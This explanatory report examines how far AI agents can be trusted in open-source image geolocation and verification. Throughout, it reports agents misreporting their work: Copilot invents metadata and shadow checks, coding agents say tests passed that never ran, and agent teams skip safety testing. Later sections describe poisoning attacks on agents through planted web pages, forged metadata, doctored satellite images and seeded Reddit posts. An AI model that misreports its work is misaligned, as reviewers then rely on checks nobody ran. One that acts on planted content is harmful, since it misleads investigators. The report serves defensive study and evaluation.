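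- used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, a tool that works out where on Earth a shadow could have fallen
- searched the records of the US Copyright Office to corroborate the photo credit.

It concluded that these methods together confirmed that John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

Nobody who knew the photo would have believed Copilot's report, but it appeared to cover all three parts of verification in the Berkeley Protocol: the file, the content and the source. An editor who checked only for those parts would have approved it. The report would have been much harder to reject if Copilot had invented the same steps but happened to name the right city.

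The Paper found a milder version of the problem in November 2026. When the models explained afterwards how they had located its ten photos, they claimed to have used map tools that they didn't necessarily have full access to. ChatGPT later wrote that it hadn't really used Google Earth to match the terrain in three dimensions. Gemini wrote that it could analyse only the satellite images and street-view screenshots available to it, and couldn't freely operate a 3D globe or search the world's satellite imagery for a match.

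ChatGPT's admission is probably true, but it is weak evidence because the model wrote both the claim and the correction, and neither is a record of what it did. Asking a model whether it used a tool therefore doesn't establish whether it did.

It isn't clear how often this happens in investigations. The Tow Center saw it on multiple occasions but couldn't give a rate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, found only one study that measured the hallucination rate of a system built for this field, and the rate was 4%.

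### Checking the agent's account against a log

The software that runs an agent can log every tool call as it happens, without any input from the model, so readers don't need the model's own account of which steps it took. If Copilot had run inside such software, a reader could have seen from the log that there was no metadata extraction, image search or shadow calculation. Any agent that does verification should have such a log so that readers can detect invented steps.

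The best evidence on how far agents' reports differ from their logs comes from programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims accompany work the agent actually did. For example, one agent reported that a new version of a website was running and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version. An investigating agent could make the same sort of mistake by running an image search on the wrong video frame.

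A second model can find most of these errors if it has the log. The same researchers built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions from the same collection of programming work. Agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log showed it had only searched the test files and never run them.

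The further agents strayed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. This is partly built into the measure, because when an agent carries out its whole plan in order, its report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log of its actions. Still, the result suggests a risk for investigations, since an agent that planned a reverse image search, hit an error and moved on might list the search in its report anyway.

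A log is only useful if it records enough to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. A reader can tell that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. For an image search, the log needs the exact image the agent submitted and the results it received.

A complete log is also slow to read. For *HANSEL* (2026), researchers marked the steps that provided evidence for the result in 96 web tasks carried out by agents. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, and only 3.1 of them were evidence. A reader who has only the log has to find those steps among the rest. The agent's own account could save a lot of time if it points to the right entries.

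### Correct findings without the evidence

Checking whether an agent cited the right entries is harder than it sounds. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work out from a log which record an agent had cited, using 64 cases from agents that handled tasks in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave "in-3" in its note as the basis for the payment.

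The log shows that the account number appeared in the bill, but to know that "in-3" means the bill, a reader needs a table that matches each label to a record.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to either name the cited record or say the evidence was insufficient. In 28 of the 64 cases, the table was needed to establish the answer.

| Result in those 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, table | Luna, no table | Luna, table |
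|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly said the evidence was insufficient | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported claim that matched the full record | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The bottom row is a subset of the one above it, and Luna also made two other errors with the table. Without the table, Sonnet correctly found every earlier record that contained the value in question. It then guessed which one the agent had cited, and in 22 cases the guess was right. Sonnet would therefore score 22 out of 28 if its answers were marked against the full record, but 2 out of 28 if they were marked on what the evidence supported.

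Adding the table was the most effective remedy. Yun and colleagues also tried replacing labels such as "in-3" with random strings, in case the familiar labels were encouraging the guesses. Without the table, this cut Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the full 64 cases wrong with the original labels. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. In the 28 cases that depended on the table, it reported insufficient evidence when the table was missing. Software like this, rather than a language model, should do the lookup wherever possible.

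A second model's agreement wouldn't have exposed the guesses. In 11 cases, both models gave the same answer, which was correct but unsupported.

This was a small, text-only test with no human investigators, and both models had extended reasoning switched off. The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one. But the same gap could easily arise in a geolocation report that cites "satellite image 3". Unless the record ties that label to a particular saved image, with its coordinates and date, a reviewer has to guess which image the agent meant.

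### What a complete log leaves unexplained

When a model decides from a picture that a bollard is German, the log of its tool calls doesn't record this, because looking at a picture isn't a tool call. The models in the GeoRC tests had no tools, so a log would have been empty and readers would have had only the written explanation. In one of those scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a bollard German, but the road was in the Czech Republic.

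A log can also be accurate while the reasoning in it is bad. When Grok placed the Valencia flood in Venice, the "Venice Beach" shirt was real, and Grok may well have run every search it reported. But it mistakenly treated a slogan on someone's clothes as evidence of where they were standing. A reader can spot this mistake only if the agent explains what it concluded from the shirt.

A log also doesn't record which features the agent matched between the photo and the satellite image, or why it rejected a neighboring street. A model's private reasoning might include this, but companies often show only a summary of it. The agent's report should therefore put the two images side by side, mark the matching features, and note any that don't match.

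Geo-Sleuth, the open-source agent in The Paper's test, partly achieves this. According to its developer, a program extracts text and metadata, runs a reverse image search and ranks the possible locations. Software then compares the photo with satellite and street-level images, and the language model examines only the best few candidates. The final report includes the supporting images and an estimated margin of error. The Paper found Geo-Sleuth's reasoning the easiest to follow of the six tools.

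## Overconfidence and how errors are caught

An agent that sometimes gets a location wrong can still be useful if its stated confidence shows which answers to doubt, or if a later check catches the mistakes. The evidence, mostly from tests of single answers or from other fields, gives little reason to trust a model's stated confidence or to treat a second model's agreement as corroboration.

### Measuring calibration

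A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and about 60% of the time when it states 60%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each one by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

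Suppose a model gives locations for 100 photos.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident, but this can't be determined from ECE alone because ECE measures the size of each gap without its direction.

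Even when a model has a low ECE, its confidence scores may not help an investigator decide which answers to recheck. The model got 64 of the 100 photos right. If it had stated 64% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but the investigator couldn't tell which 36 answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of answers left after withholding those with confidence below a cut-off, and risk, the error rate among the answers left. With a cut-off of 70%, the investigator would keep 80 answers, of which 30% are wrong. Raising the cut-off to 90% would leave only 50 answers without lowering the error rate.

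### Confidence about the country and about the exact spot

Wasi and colleagues calculated expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the models in their test of when and where photos were taken, and all four were overconfident. ECE for identifying the country ranged from 0.054 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.142 for Llama 3.2 90B, with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in between. ECE for identifying the continent ranged from 0.021 to 0.098.

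These scores don't cover the exact location. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually named the right country, but its coordinates were off by an average of 918 km. A confidence of 80% could therefore be about right for the country but far too high for the street. For example, if a model places only 20% of photos within a kilometre, an investigator who applies its 80% confidence at that scale overestimates its accuracy by 60 percentage points.

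It also isn't clear where the confidence scores came from. In their published prompt, Wasi and colleagues ask only for ten facts about the photo, not for any measure of confidence. GPT-4o mini identified the daylight phase correctly 32% of the time with an ECE of 0.051, so its average confidence was at most about 37%. That would be unusually low for confidence stated by a chatbot. The scores may instead be the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't see.

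*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested stated confidence at a precision much closer to what investigators need. Zhang and Wang showed five models a street photo and a place name, and asked whether the photo was taken within 150 metres of that place. Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. The false claims named real places between 150 metres and 6 km away. The test used 100 photos from 30 cities, and each response was a single answer.

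| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |

Overall, 83.8% of the wrong acceptances had a confidence of at least 0.8. The median confidence was 0.85 for wrong acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones, so a confidence cut-off would let most of the mistakes through. Zhang and Wang make an exception for Opus 5, which was much less confident when it wrongly accepted a claim. But its figure is based on only about 40 wrong acceptances, and the model also rejected more than half of the true claims.

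The models did use the photos. When the researchers swapped in a photo from another continent, the share of claims accepted fell to 5%, although Haiku 4.5 still accepted 18%. Small distances were the main difficulty. To separate skill from a general tendency to say yes, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones scores zero. When the false place was 150 to 300 metres away, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.68. If half of the claims were true, a model with that score and no bias towards yes or no would be right about 63% of the time. The school and the Revolutionary Guard building in Minab were closer together than any pair this test asks a model to separate.

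Training can improve a model's ECE without making its confidence depend on the evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined vision-language models trained with VL-Calibration, a method that lowered their ECE. When the researchers hid a model's own reasoning from it, its confidence rose on eight of ten benchmarks for the smaller version and nine of ten for the larger. Across the methods they compared, confidence was least sensitive to how well a model had described what was in the picture. That description matters most to an investigator, because misreading a sign should lower confidence in the location.

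### When models may decline to answer

How often a model leaves a location unnamed depends heavily on the answer form. In a second test, Zhang and Wang asked the same five models to name the city, area and building in a photo. When the form allowed "unknown", 43.6% of responses named no building. When it didn't, the figure fell to 1.6%. An investigator who requires an exact location for every photo will therefore get one for nearly all of them, including many for which the model would otherwise have given none.

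Missing answers also make scores hard to compare. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. OpenAI's o4-mini appears to have given no usable location for 61% of the photos, whereas GPT-4.1 always answered. On photos resembling social media posts, o4-mini placed 24% within a kilometre of the true location and GPT-4.1 placed 61%. If 61% of o4-mini's answers were also missing from that set, and those photos counted as misses, it placed about 62% of the photos it did answer within a kilometre. The missing answers may reflect doubt, but a model can also refuse for privacy reasons or return badly formatted text.

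ECE has a similar problem. For questions of fact, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of stated confidence in vision-language models, calculates ECE from only the questions a model attempted. If the model in the 100-photo example had declined the 20 photos it was least sure of, its error rate would have fallen from 36% to 30%, but its ECE would have risen from 0.12 to 0.125. A model's ECE can therefore get worse while the model becomes more useful to an investigator.

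An investigator could instead let the model answer everything and discard the answers with low confidence. *SIEVES* (2026) reports how many answers a system can keep this way without exceeding a set error rate. Pixel-Reasoner, a model that reasons about images, answered about 52% of questions correctly. With the error limit set at 30%, the system could keep none of its answers, because no cut-off based on the model's stated confidence brought the error rate that low. A separate program trained to select reliable answers kept 45% of them at the same limit. Filtering can therefore work, but it may need a measure of reliability other than the model's stated confidence.

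Agents that search for longer may also be less willing to decline to answer, since research modes in the Tow Center's test answered more often but weren't necessarily right more often. Columbia Journalism Review also describes chatbots often using "likely" or "appears to be" when they correctly identified a photo as real, whereas Copilot presented its invented report as confirmed. Bellingcat and GLAN's investigators use phrases such as "appears to be" to express a considered degree of doubt, so an investigator can't copy a chatbot's hedges into a report as if they meant the same thing.

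### The only measured hallucination rate

An error rate from realistic investigations would be more useful than a model's assessment of its own answers, but researchers have rarely measured one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, covers 74 studies. More than twenty of them raise concerns about hallucination, where a model presents something false or unsupported as fact. However, the only measured hallucination rate for open-source intelligence, 4%, comes from a single system.

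That system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and retrieved material from a knowledge base its developer had built for the purpose. The test data were private and curated, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. An investigator working on a strike has to search posts that may be mislabelled, copied or deliberately false, and the 4% does not measure how the system would handle those. Palmieri and colleagues describe the 4% as a floor reached under favourable conditions.

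Even on its own data, the system made mistakes that the 4% hallucination rate doesn't include. Its factual accuracy was 92%, so some false statements evidently didn't count as hallucinations. It also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. A newer model might do better on all three, but measuring its hallucination rate on real investigations would still require a new test.

The review found that researchers had concentrated on collecting and analysing information, while verification, reporting and decision support were among the least studied stages. Its count of 74 studies overstates the size of the field, because only 37 are core studies of AI in intelligence work or investigations, and 14 are about unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery. The studies were also selected by expert judgement instead of a fully repeatable search, so the review may have missed other measurements.

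In cybersecurity, for example, how well models perform depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. But in a test modelled on the daily work of threat analysts, no model tested produced acceptable results on the most complex tasks.

### Asking a second model

A second model is most useful as a check when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose two models each answer 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%. Both are right on 64%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time.

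Now suppose the models fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer 80% of the time and on a wrong one 12% of the time. When they agree, they are right 87% of the time, not much better than the 80% from one model alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The strongest models, which are the obvious choice for checking an agent's work, may therefore also be the most likely to repeat its mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others,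 it gave weaker models too much credit because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Newer results suggest that models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Voting can lose to the best model just because the others are weaker, so the 87% is better evidence of shared errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

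None of these tests used photos. When models try to locate a photo, a wrong answer can be anywhere on Earth, so two models should rarely choose the same wrong street by chance. Agreement on an exact spot should therefore be better evidence than agreement on a multiple-choice answer. But models can also share a bias toward a famous place, as when many of the older ones in Bellingcat's test wrongly placed a Ferris wheel in Scheveningen. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, often Francis, and so got the date and photographer wrong. Columbia Journalism Review suggests this was because the chatbots had seen far more pictures of Francis.

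A checker may also lose some of its independence if it sees the first model's answer. Zhang and Wang gave their models photos with a note such as "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 km from the true location. The models named X in about a quarter of responses. At sites where the models had struggled without a hint, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the hint was, for hints up to 3 km away. These hints came from a user, but a second model that is told "the first agent places this near X" receives much the same kind of hint.

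Warning the models that the hint might be wrong raised accuracy by about four percentage points at sites with clear visual clues, but made no detectable difference at other sites. Zhang and Wang also made three of the models list the visible infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain before answering. The models filled in the lists, but their accuracy didn't detectably change. Qian and colleagues had also found that more reasoning doesn't reliably help when a photo contains few clues.

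Giving the checker different evidence may be better. Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking Déjà Vu* on systems that robots use to recognise places. The first program finds the most similar image in a database, and a vision-language model then compares the two images to decide whether they show the same place. The model is told to look for permanent structures, compare their arrangement, search for inconsistencies, and assume the places differ unless there is strong evidence of a match. Investigators do something similar when they compare a photo with street-level imagery.

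With the best models, the check raised precision (the share of accepted matches that were correct) by an average of 16%, but it still accepted 29% of the false matches. On a set of photos chosen to test long-term changes to buildings, precision was only 57–78%, depending on the systems used. Investigators face the same difficulty when the only available imagery predates a war. Waheed and colleagues also had the system accept a match whenever the model refused to answer, whereas an investigation would need to reject it.

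### Agents working in teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents can check less when they work in teams, even though splitting an investigation among several agents seems to offer more chances to catch a mistake. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, who each built one part.

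The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured how much teams of agents and single agents sacrificed patient safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

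Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the complete software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviours explained them less well.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished software, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat.

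Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks was an investigation. Still, verification systems such as AgentFact divide the work similarly. One agent might correctly locate a building while another correctly dates a different clip, and neither would notice that the two findings don't belong together. It would be sensible to make one agent responsible for the complete finding and give it a written list of what the finding must establish.

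### Whether people catch the errors

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help to collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verification. How well this works depends on how many of the AI's errors the analysts catch. If an agent is wrong in 10 of every 100 findings and a reviewer catches eight of the errors, two get through. If the reviewer usually trusts the agent and catches only three, seven get through with a person's approval.

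The review describes an experiment which suggests that expertise alone may not be enough to catch errors. Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write false reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the false reports genuine about as often as the real ones. The sample was small, and the experiment tested whether people could recognise invented text, not whether they would defer to an agent that had located a photo. But GPT-2 writes much worse than current models, so a newer model's false reports would probably be at least as convincing.

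Reviewers may also not know what kinds of mistakes to look for. The review cites a study of experienced threat analysts whose median familiarity with language models was 2 out of 5. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that people without some expertise can't tell when a model is making things up.

A person and a model can catch different problems if they work separately. While preparing their test, Zhang and Wang had a person and a vision model independently check 429 photos for anything that would make them unsuitable. The two agreed on 80% of the photos, but mostly on ones where neither found a problem. Agreement beyond chance was slight (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

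Nine of the photos had GPS coordinates printed in the frame, which would have given away the answer. The model flagged six of them. The person excluded eight, one of them only because the model had flagged it, and both missed the ninth. This check covered raw photos, but the procedure would be easy to apply to an agent's findings. A reviewer could locate a sample of photos without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets of locations. If the sample included some findings with known errors, the organisation could also measure how many its reviewers catch, and whether they catch fewer when they see the agent's answer first.

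## Planted evidence and other manipulation

In 2025 Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, put false GPS coordinates in the metadata of some images and asked OpenAI's o3 to locate them. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 read coordinates in suburban Bangkok and rejected them as "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene" in the picture.

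The trial was small, as Patterson played only five rounds against o3 and Willison quotes only one rejection. o3 read the metadata because Patterson had reminded it to. The forgery was easy to spot because it placed an Andean scene in Asia. False locations within a few kilometres of the true one are harder to reject, and the models that Zhang and Wang tested accepted 37.7% of them.

Open-source investigators depend on material that anyone can post, including the people they are investigating, who can often guess what the investigators will search for. A forger with something to hide would probably choose a nearby location for the fake. The forger can also test the fake on a commercial AI agent before posting it, and keep adjusting it until the agent accepts it.

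### False metadata

Some models resist forged metadata because they don't use it. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered or forged the location data in test photos. On its own, o3 named the right country for 52% of the altered photos and 50% of the originals. The researchers conclude that their agent, which ran on o3 and could use reverse image search, doesn't rely on metadata either.

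Ignoring metadata protects a model from false coordinates, but an investigator also needs to know that somebody forged them. A false GPS tag on a strike video would be a good reason to look harder at whoever posted it.

Programs that check a claimed time and place against the light in the picture can catch some forgeries. Zhang and Wang report that one based on shadows flagged 91.5% of falsified photos, and that a 2022 system raised accuracy at detecting false timestamps from 59.0% to 81.1%. An agent could use such a program, though the program would still miss a timestamp that was wrong by only a few minutes.

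### Doctored signs and satellite images

Recycled footage such as the Kyiv clip can deceive people without editing. Chatbots failed to recognise most of the AI-generated videos in NewsGuard's test, and changing only the words on a sign can badly mislead a model.

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used image-editing software to make several versions of each of 5,111 scenes. In one version, the signs suggested a different location from the rest of the picture. Twenty models gave coordinates for each version, without tools or written reasoning. The false signs raised their median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of answers were within 50 km of the place on the false sign.

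Some of the harm came from distraction, since even unrelated words that named no particular place added an average of 959 km to the error, compared with the same scenes with the text erased. False place names added 1,577 km. Accuracy dropped most for photos whose original signs had identified a specific place. Investigators also value those signs most, as with the clinic sign in Minab, so they should check that the same sign appears in another picture of the location.

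False text can also make a model more likely to answer. When *GEO-Detective* added incorrect place labels to photos, o3 named the correct country for 39% of them, down from 50%, and declined to locate 15%, down from 33%. These figures imply that it named the wrong country for about 46%, up from 17%.

Satellite images can also be false. In *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that appeared as forest on Yandex Maps because somebody had covered the buildings with copied squares of trees. The repeated pattern revealed the edit, and images from other providers showed buildings and paved areas there. Strick notes that a less repetitive edit, perhaps one made with AI, could have been harder to spot from the image alone.

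Trusting whatever most map providers show can mislead an investigator. For a military area in Seoul, Naver Maps showed copied forest, Google Earth showed a blur, and only Esri's archive of satellite images showed the buildings and roads. Providers can also buy from the same satellite company, so two matching images may both come from one altered original. Images bought directly can be altered too. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel, a Dutch air base, showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons store.

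A fake can also show damage that really happened. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an attack. The German broadcaster DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "before" image was genuine but the "after" image was AI-generated. Other satellite images showed real damage at the base. An agent that found those images might wrongly conclude that they corroborate the fake.

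No published test appears to measure whether agents compare imagery from different satellite providers. An agent that checks only one provider could reject the correct location because that provider's map shows trees where the photo shows a building.

### False claims on many websites

Someone who wants to mislead an investigation can also publish the same false account on many websites. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained web search.

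Much of the increase in false claims came from the chatbots answering more questions. If every answer without a false claim was correct, they answered 51% of questions correctly in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%, which is clearly worse but not close to double.

The rate also varies from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20%, compared with 35% a month later. According to Dataconomy's *ai chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the August audit used ten false claims and three styles of prompt, one of them malicious, so a few difficult claims could change the result a lot. Euronews (2025) lists rates for individual chatbots from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found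 a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism and disinformation, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Of these, 18% cited Russian state media or other sites attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for prompts that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing its claims, so these figures aren't error rates.

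When asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT once cited an article that an Azerbaijani website had republished from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article appeared next to verified sources, and a reader who saw only the Azerbaijani site's name wouldn't have known it came from RT.

Blocking known propaganda sites doesn't fully solve this. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, describes a chatbot that had stopped citing Pravda's websites but later used its material again through posts on VK, a Russian social network. But Pravda's reach is uncertain, because ISD found only two links to it in all 300 answers.

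The most recent results are better. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines did worse. In 18 of 120 searches (15%), all the relevant results on the first page gave false information. Unlike NewsGuard's audits, this test used no malicious prompts, so the chatbots' lower failure rate doesn't show how much they had improved since January.

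The chatbots fully debunked the stories only about three-quarters of the time. Huo describes Meta AI attributing a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph. An investigator would have needed to know in the first sentence that *Le Point* had never published the story.

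Existing fact-checks also make these tests easier than verifying claims about a new event. Abu-Fadel cites research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

A subject with little reliable coverage is called a data void, and one planted page can influence answers about it. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published one page on each of 56 such subjects, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of answers, usually as a cited source. The figure was 42.3% when the page was on an established site or on a new site that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

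Chatbots gave a warning for only 26.8% of the planted material they cited or used. Asking sceptically made the manipulation only slightly less successful. The researchers count breaking news as a data void, a topic with little reliable information online, so an agent may be particularly easy to mislead in the first hours after an attack, when newsrooms most want quick answers.

### Copies that look like corroboration

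Ten accounts that repost one video of an explosion provide one piece of evidence. A second person's video from another angle can corroborate the first, because that person recorded it separately. Likewise, if five news outlets rewrite one ministry's statement, the ministry is still the only source.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They then tested whether models treat copies as independent support. Each model read reports containing false statements about invented people and judged whether the statements were true. The models made only single judgements and couldn't search for anything themselves.

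| Model | Accepted with one report | With three identical copies | With three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were far more likely to accept a false statement after seeing it three times than after seeing it once, and a note that the reports shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false statements after one report and 76% after three, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it rejected every false statement and every true one. If it had counted the three copies as one source, it should have kept accepting about 64% of the false statements.

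These models are old or small, so current agents may do better. But people in the experiment had to tell the models which reports were copies, and an agent working on a real case would have to find that out on its own.

Metales and colleagues had more success with software that groups copies and shows the model only one from each group. A text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited copies. Counting the groups still isn't safe, because one missed copy is enough to make a lie appear to have two sources. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%.

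Matching text also caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded. The researchers therefore added a second check, which looks at how many names, dates, figures and quotations are new:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If a later article contains ten such items and eight of them also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

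On 15,084 real articles that contained inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims without the checks. With both checks running, it accepted 9% of plain copies, 14% of rewrites, and 34% of rewrites that included invented details. Llama improved by similar amounts. However, the two models also accepted 2.4 and 10 percentage points fewer true claims.

The second check detected only 17% of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures. Five outlets rewriting one ministry's statement could still be counted as several sources. Neither check detects two people who agree on a lie and describe it separately.

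*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter way to grade agents. A judge traces each source the agent cites to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. The agent passes only if its sources have at least two different roots. An organisation could apply the same rule before accepting an agent's claim that a finding is corroborated.

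### Planted pages in an agent's search results

Agents that run many searches before writing a report have more chances to notice a false page than a chatbot that searches once. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that added one unreliable website to real search results in each of 300 cases. The attack's highest success rate was 90.5%, which isn't the rate for a typical agent. False claims that were hard to verify were the most dangerous.

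The survey also describes evidence that modern agents often cross-check, which weakens the effect of a single false page. The attack became significantly more successful when every search returned a false result and the false results supported one another. A state with many websites could do something close to this, which makes counting sources an especially risky way to verify a claim.

One defence is to remove material that ordinary users can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) simulated an attacker who had planted text throughout a Reddit forum. Agents cited the planted text in 30–53% of cases, although it made up only 0.5–4% of what they retrieved. Dropping all user-generated pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Those tests covered subjects such as investments and restaurants. In a war crimes investigation,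 posts by ordinary users are often the evidence, so dropping them would discard the material the agent is meant to verify.

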